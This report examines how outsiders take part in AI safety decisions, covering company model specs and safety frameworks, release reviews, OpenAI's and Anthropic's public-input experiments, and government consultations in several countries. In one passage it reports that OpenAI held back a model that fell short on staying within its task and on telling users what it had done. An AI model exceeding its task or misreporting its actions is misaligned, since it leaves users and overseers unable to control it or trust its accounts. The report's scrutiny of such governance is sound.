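# Public participation in AI safety decisions: how outsiders propose rules, challenge releases and get answers

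## Who makes AI safety decisions, and what can it mean for outsiders to take part?

Public participation in AI safety decisions means that outsiders, people with no vote in those decisions, still have some part in them. Outsiders include members of the public, civil society groups, independent researchers and affected businesses. The decisions concern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers now test whether these models can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and someone has to decide what to do about the results.

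In late 2026, the developer usually makes the safety decisions about its AI. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, but an AI company mostly approves its own models, within limits set by a few laws. An outsider who wants a say needs to know which decision they are trying to influence. Different people are in charge of the rules for a model's behaviour, the company's safety framework, the release of a particular model and the law, and the public sees more of some of these decisions than of others.

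### Who decides what

Rules for model behaviour cover, for example, when a model should refuse a request and how frank it should be about what it does not know. OpenAI keeps its rules in a public document, the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic calls its comparable document a constitution. Each company writes its own rules. It may first survey the public on questions it chooses, but most people see the text only after the company posts it. They can then compare the model's conduct with the text, though OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

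A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and for the safeguards each level of risk requires. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is typical. It sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon. For models past that point, Anthropic plans automatic filters, controls on which trusted users can bypass them, and an ongoing search, with bounties, for ways around them.

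Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say over who sits on the board. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, senior staff and an internal Safety Advisory Group may propose updates. The legal department runs the process, and a board committee and the directors of the Irish subsidiary oversee material updates. OpenAI may publish its list of changes, with the reasons for them, up to 30 days after the update. Neither company's procedure includes a stage for outsiders to comment on a draft.

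While the framework is a plan, a risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. In the weapons example, Anthropic has to report what tests showed about a model's ability to help such a person, which safeguards were running and how well they worked, how much risk remained, and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists.

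The release decision is whether to make a model available outside the company, to everyone or to selected users. In September 2026, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

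No outsider had a vote on that. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company keeps alongside its newer safety framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each step, from sealed-off training to use by employees and then to outside release.

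The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public lacks details of when and why this happened. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway.

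How much the public learns before a release is largely up to the developer. On 1 September 2026, before launching its Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, a rating the company had never given before. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level but had not done so. Otherwise, safety evidence tends to come out with the product, as when OpenAI publishes its safety findings with each frontier release. US government requests to hold a model back, such as those discussed in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, add a stage that outsiders do not see.

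Legislatures and regulators make public law, which is the most open of these decisions to outsiders in advance. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) recounts that Congress created the Federal Register in 1935, which only told citizens what their government was doing. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave them the chance to comment. Under notice-and-comment rulemaking, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and answers the significant ones before the rule is final.

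On AI, though, the law often regulates companies' decisions only indirectly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developers choose those thresholds. Outsiders who get the law amended can therefore change what every large developer it covers must write down, but they still have to persuade a company to lower a particular threshold.

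OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for governments to do more, through common rules on transparency and public institutions that can test models before release. "Democratic" here means action by governments, not a role for the public in making decisions. By early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, were arguing that society should decide how far AI may surpass human abilities. They left open how such limits would be enforced and what part governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

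### Five levels of taking part

Taking part can mean anything from reading an announcement to casting a binding vote. The usual tool for distinguishing these levels is the Spectrum of Public Participation, which Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno developed for the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution* dates the spectrum to 1998. At each level, the decision-maker makes a promise to the public. The promises below are paraphrased from IAP2 (2018), but the AI examples are not from IAP2.

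| Level | Promise to the public | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | We will keep you informed | OpenAI publishes safety findings when it releases a model |
| Consult | We will also listen, acknowledge your concerns and tell you how your input influenced the decision | A US agency asked in 2024 for comments on AI models that anyone can download |
| Involve | We will work with you so that the options directly reflect your concerns, and tell you how your input influenced the decision | Nearest case: Anthropic had 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for Claude |
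| Collaborate | We will seek your advice in devising solutions and adopt it as far as possible | None known for a safety framework or a release |
| Empower | We will implement what you decide | None known for a safety framework or a release |

Placing the Anthropic exercise in the "Involve" row is a judgement call. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, count it among the more ambitious company experiments. Participants supplied their own rules, which goes beyond commenting on a draft, but IAP2 defines "Involve" as working with the public throughout the process. In public law, the "Empower" level has a familiar form, the ballot initiative, in which a proposed law goes to a popular vote if enough voters sign for it.

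The "Consult" promise is stricter than the everyday meaning of the word. A ministry that invites comments and reads them all still breaks the promise if it doesn't say what it did with them.

IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Public Participation Spectrum* treats different levels as legitimate depending on the goals, the time and resources available, and how worried people are, so a higher level in the table is not always better. IAP2 has been revising the spectrum and ran a survey on the proposals until 17 June (IAP2, 2026). JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that the working group recommended in late July that the bottom level, "Inform", should stop counting as participation, because one-way communication gives people no influence over a decision. IAP2 had not yet adopted the change when she wrote. If it does,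 publishing a safety framework or a risk report will no longer count as participation on this scale, even if the document is useful.

### Proposing, challenging, getting an answer, having the means

The spectrum describes roles that a decision-maker offers outsiders, but they may also want something nobody has offered them. For example, a hospital's head of computer security might fear that an upcoming model will make attacks on hospitals easier.

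An outsider may want to propose a rule, such as one requiring developers to warn hospitals some weeks before releasing a model with strong hacking skills. At OpenAI, everyone listed as able to propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework works for the company or helps run it. The company "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders, so OpenAI decides whether to ask and whom.

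Or she may want to challenge the release itself, by taking her objection to someone who can delay it, attach conditions or stop it. Anthropic has a channel for reporting breaches of its own policy, with protection against retaliation, but it is for staff. OpenAI takes incident reports from users and the press, but those concern things that have already gone wrong rather than objections to a future release.

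An outsider may settle for an answer, in which the company says it considered her objection and explains why it accepted or rejected it. She can get an answer without having any power to challenge the decision, or challenge it successfully without getting much of an explanation, though people who ask for "a voice" often don't distinguish between the two.

All of this takes time, technical knowledge and usually money, so she may also need the means to take part. Cohen and Suzor stress that participation is costly, and that companies which want more of it will probably have to cover the direct costs of people who are not already involved. They also argue that outsiders need to be able to organise, that power should not be concentrated in one place, and that challengers need information from sources other than the company they are challenging. A hospital association could meet the first condition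 right away, but the other two depend on how the institutions are designed.

### Why let outsiders in, and why hesitate

Some people argue that participation leads to better decisions. Aaronson and Moreno observe that officials who struggle to understand AI rely on the academics and business leaders who develop it or invest in it, and that these advisers often have a direct interest in what is decided. People outside these groups have different knowledge. Cohen and Suzor give the example of harassment. Nearly everyone wants to be free from it, but a specific threat may fall mainly on a minority, and people who have never faced that threat may not recognise it. A developer who polls for the average preference will miss it too. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that public worries can help policymakers spot problems and rank them.

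The other reason is legitimacy, which would matter even if experts reached the same answer alone. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that private firms are making choices of constitutional importance in private, on schedules the public neither sets nor sees. In a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, cited by Aaronson and Moreno, only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. But the same respondents preferred AI developers when asked who should regulate AI, so the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Rose points to Taiwan, where former digital minister Audrey Tang credits new forms of public engagement, among other reforms, with raising citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Other events in those six years may also have affected trust,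 and trust can rise whether or not policy improves.

The obvious worry about public participation is that few people can tell whether a test for weapons knowledge is any good. Some of the developers' critics would rather give the job to other specialists. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, reacting to the GPT-6.1 Astra decision in KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, wanted independent regulators with government approval to monitor and verify safety. Rose's answer is for the public to set values and priorities and for experts to work out the implementation.

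Technical questions are hard to separate from questions of values in practice. OpenAI wants to base limits on superintelligence partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This seemingly technical choice would help determine how far AI may go, and InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Anthropic's risk reports are expert documents, but each must include a judgement on whether the benefits to the world justify the danger, which is a question of values.

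Another objection is that AI development moves too fast for public participation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month, which leaves little room for a comment period. Delay can also do harm if rivals do not wait. Anthropic argues that when one developer pauses and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This objection is strongest against participation in single releases, and it applies to some frameworks more than others. Anthropic went through five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had gone 17 months without an update when Not For Private Gain complained about it, so OpenAI had time to consult people.

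Secrecy weakens outsiders' arguments. According to Brundage (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make one. But a developer can always tell a critic that she has not seen the evidence, and she often cannot know whether it would have changed her mind.

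The remaining doubt is that participation may be captured and end up serving those who already have power. Aaronson and Moreno say that calls for comment mostly attract policy insiders who already have other ways to influence a government. A company that hosts the process can pick the participants and the questions, and Cohen and Suzor warn that it may leave out, deliberately or not, whatever threatens its commercial aims. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes this charge against OpenAI, arguing that the company's experiments with public input were never connected to its decisions about releases. Cohen and Suzor want outsiders to be able to contest decisions as well as be consulted, so that they can raise issues the company would rather avoid.

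## What happens when an AI company asks the public to help write its rules?

AI companies have mostly asked the public for help with the rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is an unusually full account of one attempt. It describes how a survey of about 1,000 people led to edits in the Model Spec, and it covers both the requests the company accepted and those it turned down.

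OpenAI had reported similar pilot studies in February 2025, in which around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and some of them proposed rules. It wrote that early insights had "directly informed some modifications". In the August study, participants saw sample conversations but no rules, and OpenAI worked out from their reactions what rules they would want.

### From rankings to proposed rules

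The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States. They all had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI picked the prompts, which were artificial and covered subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

For each prompt, a participant ranked four possible answers. OpenAI had generated three of them to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Participants also explained their ranking, scored a ready-made list of criteria for a good answer and wrote their own criteria. Each person did between five and 20 prompts, so OpenAI collected between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings.

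OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, and had it rank the same four answers as someone applying the Spec would. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about what the model will discuss: politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

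OpenAI's list of limitations mentions pairwise preferences, so the 80% probably counts pairs of answers. Four answers make six pairs. A participant who swaps the Ranker's first and second choices but otherwise matches its order agrees with it on five of the six pairs, or 83%, while someone ranking at random would agree on about half. By that measure 80% is a lot of agreement, but it is hard to tell how much of it is agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the model on data related to human preferences, so the Ranker might order the answers much as people do even without the Spec. Running it without the Spec would show how far agreement falls, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

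OpenAI tried two ways of using the disagreements to reword the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked at cases where people and the Ranker differed and proposed edits. The Ranker then ranked the answers again under the edited text, and OpenAI selected the edits that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it.

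The researcher caught things that the automated version missed. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects the manual approach to stop working as the number of participants grows. The automated version can handle more participants, but its results depend on how one particular model interprets the Spec. An edit that changes GPT-5's rankings could mean something else to a human reader or a different model.

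Neither version included going back to the participants. OpenAI concedes that the only way to know whether people wanted a proposed change would be to ask them directly.

### What OpenAI accepted and what it refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Reviewers weighed what participants wanted against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy and risks that would not show up in a ranking of four answers. They also considered whether a model could reliably do what a proposed rule required, such as working out a user's intent. The research team kept rewriting the proposals during the review.

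OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A clarification fixes wording that could be misread, where participants wanted what OpenAI already intended. A change of principle applies where participants wanted something else. OpenAI warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. No user or business customer can switch off the rules at the top.

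The best-documented change that OpenAI adopted is a clarification about political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, reproduces the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive political content as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic or politician. The new wording was in force in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) by 27 October. In one example there, the model agrees to write a persuasive speech for a named candidate.

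Many participants wanted to go further and have the model tailor political content to particular people. OpenAI refused because this risked large-scale political targeting of individuals. Under the October 2025 text, if a 41-year-old father of two describes himself and asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate, it may give him information and general arguments for the other side, but not a case built around his circumstances. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate.

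A large share of participants also supported letting consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI largely agreed, having already said it was looking for a way to allow this, but it postponed the change to do more research and product work on how to allow it responsibly. Users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec came out in May 2024. Seventeen months later, OpenAI was still "exploring" the question and barred erotica outside contexts such as science, news and art.

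In these three cases, OpenAI made the change participants wanted when it clarified what the company already meant. It rejected a change of principle, and it put off a change whose aim it shared until the product could support it. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) similarly treats the distinction between clarifications and changes of principle as a sign that the provider still decides the fundamental values.

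### What became of the changes

OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Model Spec with a changelog, so anyone can compare them. It is harder to find out why a sentence changed. The 12 September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions "several other improvements based on public input gathered via a Collective Alignment process", but doesn't link any of them to what participants asked for. A proper response log would link each proposal to any change it led to.

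Two other passages in the October 2025 version fit the study's findings. One tells the model to respond supportively to indirect expressions of suicidal feeling, such as a user's remark that everyone might be better off if they went away. The other is an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" as lacking scientific validity. Participants and the Ranker had differed on this kind of criticism of pseudoscience. The participants may have influenced both passages, but OpenAI might have written the first without the study, because it was also expanding its mental health guidance that autumn and had mental health experts advising it on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress.

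The release notes do not mention the study after September 2025. The entries for the October and December 2025 updates and for August 2026 cover other topics, including well-being, teenagers and false premises. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still named collective alignment as a kind of public feedback the company was investing in.

The 29 October 2026 version changed much more. The Argentine news site Infobae, which went through the changelog, reports new sections on context and human oversight, a lower rank for the rule about controlling side effects, and the removal of most of the detailed style guidance. It doesn't list any changes on political content, so the 2025 clarification has probably survived in some form. OpenAI invited comments on the values and trade-offs in the new text, but only when it published the finished version.

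The public might well have had views on some of those edits. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in his newsletter, thezvi, and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. But he objected that OpenAI had deleted "love humanity" and "be curious" as mere matters of style. He considers them values and would have ranked them higher.

OpenAI cut the style guidance on the grounds that a model should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. It had already written in the 2025 study that no single set of behaviours would suit everyone, and had pointed to personalisation. If people can set the tone of their own chatbot, they have less need to agree on one. Personalisation doesn't help resolve disputes over what the model may do to other people, such as writing the letter designed to manipulate a neighbour, because the neighbour doesn't control the settings.

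### Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution

In 2023, two years before OpenAI's study, Anthropic let the public write rules in their own words. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say over new technology, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

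The researchers removed unsuitable statements and merged ones that overlapped. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept statements that were popular in both. They then rewrote these as instructions for choosing the better of two answers, which was the form Anthropic's training method required.

Anthropic estimated that the public's constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with the one its own staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what a model should avoid.

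Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and compared them. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. They also reflected similar political views. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Using the public's constitution did not produce a worse model in this trial, but these were small research models, and the researchers made many choices in turning the raw statements into the final text, any of which could have affected the result.

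The experiment had one documented effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution, one that encourages respect for disability rights. This is a good example of influence because the company named both the change and its source, but it was only one principle out of everything the participants wrote.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains how Claude should think and why. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it did not mention a survey or vote of the public. For later versions, it said it would probably consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. This suggests that the 2023 participants influenced the new constitution only indirectly,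 if at all.

The change of format may be part of the reason. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. The public can vote on a one-line rule, and a company can add it to a list. It is much less clear how 1,000 people would vote on a long argument about good judgement, or what the company should do if they liked half of it. They could still comment on a draft or choose between two versions of a passage.

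### Is this participation-washing?

"Participation-washing" means inviting the public in so that a decision looks legitimate, without giving them any power over it. Participants in OpenAI's study did not choose the questions, see the final proposals, or vote on what went into the Model Spec, which supports the charge of participation-washing. OpenAI lists the first two among the study's limitations, along with the worry that a heavily automated process may not confer enough legitimacy.

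Anthropic's experiment does better on the first point, because people could raise subjects the researchers had not thought of. They also voted on individual statements, but not on the edited constitution or on whether Anthropic would use it in a product.

OpenAI's presentation of its results also deserves some scepticism. Its summary says that people largely agree with the Spec and that "we adopted changes from the disagreements". Someone who read only that would not guess that participants asked for tailored political content and erotica and got neither.

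But a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have published those two refusals and its reasons for them. OpenAI also released the participants' responses as a public dataset, so other researchers can test its conclusions or draw up different rules from the same answers. In IAP2's terms, this comes close to keeping the "Consult" promise. "Washing" is too strong a word for this, though it would be fair if OpenAI presented the study as a way for the public to govern its models.

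OpenAI has reasons for keeping the final decision, and political targeting is the strongest example. A message aimed at one voter may satisfy both the user who requests it and a survey participant who ranks it, but the harm comes when millions of people request such messages. Participants judged each answer on its own, and OpenAI points out that they could back erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. The sample was also small and limited to people who read English, so participants had no obvious mandate to set rules for everyone else who uses ChatGPT.

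Some of these problems come from the way OpenAI designed the study, though. It showed people isolated answers, so their failure to weigh wider effects is a weak reason for not asking them more. OpenAI could have shown the same 1,000 people the proposed rule on political targeting and its own argument against it, then asked for their views again. If most of them had changed their minds, the refusal would have been much easier to defend. Otherwise, OpenAI could still have refused, but it would have been overruling an informed majority. OpenAI itself says more deliberation and expert input should come before any more consequential change.

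Some of the company's other reasons are self-interested. One of OpenAI's three goals for the Model Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. A business that may be sued over what its model says has a legitimate interest in controlling the rules. But when participants want a rule that would embarrass OpenAI, the company has a stake in the decision, and outsiders can't see how much that stake counted in the internal review.

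Critics who want more than a better survey disagree about what to ask the public for. Jessica Dai, who ran a small conference on the subject at UC Berkeley, argues in *Who is the public?* (2026) that people have important things to say about their experiences with AI, but that decision-makers rarely listen. Dai wants to use that feedback to build evaluations of AI systems, since evaluations can influence important decisions. This would avoid the problem of pre-selected prompts, because users would be reporting what had happened to them.

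Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, makes a proposal, so far untried, that would take the final say away from the companies. A standing panel of 100 Americans chosen by lot would select three model constitutions, and companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train models on one of them. Members of the public could submit their own constitution if they collected 100,000 electronic signatures. A developer could still decline and give up the contracts, so the plan depends on how much it wants the government's business.

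For now, companies can set up these exercises more or less as they like. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that there is little independent guidance on writing model specs at all.

Even a much better exercise of this kind would not affect most safety decisions. OpenAI describes its safety testing and monitoring as separate work that complements the Spec. Participants could ask for franker answers about conspiracy theories, but they had no say in which tests a model must pass or whether to release it. Within the Spec, the ban on detailed help with biological or chemical weapons is in the top tier, where OpenAI is least willing to change a rule at the public's request.

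## Do governments use the comments they invite on AI rules?

Governments can often ignore the public's suggestions as easily as companies can. A US agency that proposes a binding rule has a legal duty to respond to significant comments, but governments have often invited comments on AI before proposing a rule, or for non-binding documents. In those cases, officials decide how much to explain.

A consultation usually begins with a call for comments and a background paper or draft. People have a few weeks to reply. Staff sort the replies into themes and summarise them. Whoever is in charge then writes the final text, and may or may not explain what changed.

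Input can get lost at every step. The hospital security chief who wants an early-warning rule may never hear about the call for comments, or the call may cover other topics. If she submits her proposal, someone may file it under "cybersecurity concerns", and a minister who reads only the summary will learn that people worry about cybersecurity but not what rule she proposed. Even if a warning rule appears in the final text, she can't tell whether her comment influenced it unless the government explains where the rule came from.

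### Three governments, 909 comments

Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. For each, they examined how and when the government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the comments.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
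|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Discussion paper on responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| What followed | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

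The US agency was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and technology. Its head announced the call for comments in a speech at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and NTIA then published it in the Federal Register. The notice contained 52 questions, and most commenters answered only one or two. In Colombia, the science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call. One of the 73 respondents reported trouble finding it.

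Australia's government tried harder to get public input. Besides taking written comments, it held a town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables with 204. While the consultation was open, a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more eager to comment.

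Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. This looks right for Colombia, the only one of the three that published both a draft and a final version of the same text. The government wrote in the final roadmap that citizens' feedback had improved it, and the ministry told Moreno by email that it had incorporated relevant contributions. But Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes that came from the consultation. The ministry published it six days after comments closed. Staff could have read the 73 forms in that time, so the speed doesn't prove that they ignored them. But if the comments had led to changes, the ministry could have listed them on a single page.

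Aaronson and Moreno place Australia on the same level as the other two, which seems too harsh. The government had no draft rule to change, but its interim response set out what it had heard and what it planned to do. It answered suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. It also linked requests for specialised oversight to a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, which worked until September 2024. The government might have set up that group anyway, and an advisory group is not a rule. Still, the government explained itself, which is most of what IAP2's "Consult" promise requires.

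In the United States, NTIA wrote that it had based the findings of its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) "in large part" on the feedback it received. Aaronson's separate study of this consultation, *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), states that the final report included no details about the public response, but the report's endnotes quote many commenters by name. One endnote cites 17 comments on marginal risk, the danger that a downloadable model adds to what people can already do with other models or a search engine. NTIA adopted this way of judging the risks.

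But all 17 of those comments came from organisations or groups of researchers, while individuals had sent about three-quarters of the total. A quotation also shows only that someone at NTIA read the comment. The agency did not publish a draft of its recommendations first, so outsiders can't see whether the comments changed them. Aaronson tried to find out, but NTIA cancelled a discussion it had arranged with her for October 2024.

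It is also unclear whether NTIA should have done what most commenters wanted. Commenters tended to support openly available models, and NTIA recommended monitoring these models for now instead of restricting them. But in a 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites, 23% of respondents supported "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 47% opposed it. Most of the named commenters had a direct stake in the question, so following the comments could have moved the government further from public opinion.

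### Canada's 64,600 answers

Canada got a much bigger response when it asked for help with its AI strategy in October 2025. ISED, the innovation ministry, reports in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) that more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. It was the ministry's largest public consultation ever, though only about three in every 10,000 Canadians took part.

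ISED sorted the answers with a survey tool and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models grouped the answers into themes, and staff checked the results at several stages. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, complained in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the summary did not say how many respondents raised each theme. ISED wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, but not how many did. It also reported worries about privacy, jobs and the environment without numbers.

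ISED said its system put at least 90% of responses in the right category, but it did not publish the prompts or explain how it measured success. At that rate, the models could have misfiled up to about 6,500 responses. Random mistakes would not distort the broad themes much, but consistent ones could. For instance, if the models tended to file complaints about data centres under "infrastructure", environmental worries would look rarer than they were.

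The ministry (ISED) did publish the full data file, so journalists could make their own count. In BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, language about AI's economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and language about its harms in 34.6%. Words about productivity appeared in 21% and words about environmental harm in 27%, although ISED had listed adopting AI to raise productivity as its second major theme. Keywords are a crude measure, since someone who complains that privacy rules are too strict also uses the word "privacy". But the counts did raise the question of how ISED had weighted the responses, which the minister's office did not answer.

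Another problem was that the government gave the public 30 days to comment because it was in a hurry to finish the strategy by the end of 2025. Scassa objects in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The prime minister did not announce the strategy until 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). That was seven months after the consultation ended, so the government could have given people another month to comment.

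Canada did not publish a draft either, so it is hard to tell what the comments changed. In his introduction to ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, AI minister Evan Solomon writes that it "reflects their voices", but he does not say which measures came from which submissions. The first of the strategy's six pillars is protecting Canadians, which matches concerns raised in the comments. But by the time the strategy came out, public debate had also moved towards safety, as the news site CFJC Today reported, and Solomon had been meeting labour leaders, environmentalists and young people. The strategy contains no plans for AI-specific regulation, according to Geist's *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), and relies on other measures such as updated privacy rules.

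### The EU writes a code with about 1,000 participants

The most elaborate of these exercises was the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act sets out in broad terms what developers of these models must do, and the Code describes one way to do it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

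In July 2024, the European Commission invited people to take part in drafting its AI Code. It ran an open consultation that drew almost 430 submissions, and it appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code and lead four working groups. About 1,000 people took part. The experts published a first draft in November 2024 and a third in March 2025, with meetings and written comments after each round. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025.

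Developers had an additional way to take part. In its original call, the Commission promised them dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups, and promised everyone else the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It reports that fifteen US companies were on the list for the workshops, nearly half of the total. Its sources said that the other participants never received the minutes.

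Those participants could send written comments on the drafts, but they had little chance to speak. In working group meetings, they submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the Commission's AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled the organisers telling them that only minor changes were still possible. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that, toward the end, the Commission gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director.

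The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements of workshops for developers. It had given a better defence when it announced the first workshop, pointing out that the Code is mainly addressed to developers. They would have to carry out the tests, and they know which ones are practical. This is a good reason to meet them separately, but it doesn't explain why other participants didn't receive the minutes.

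Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Other participants did outnumber developers, but many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the openness of the process but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required a barrier.

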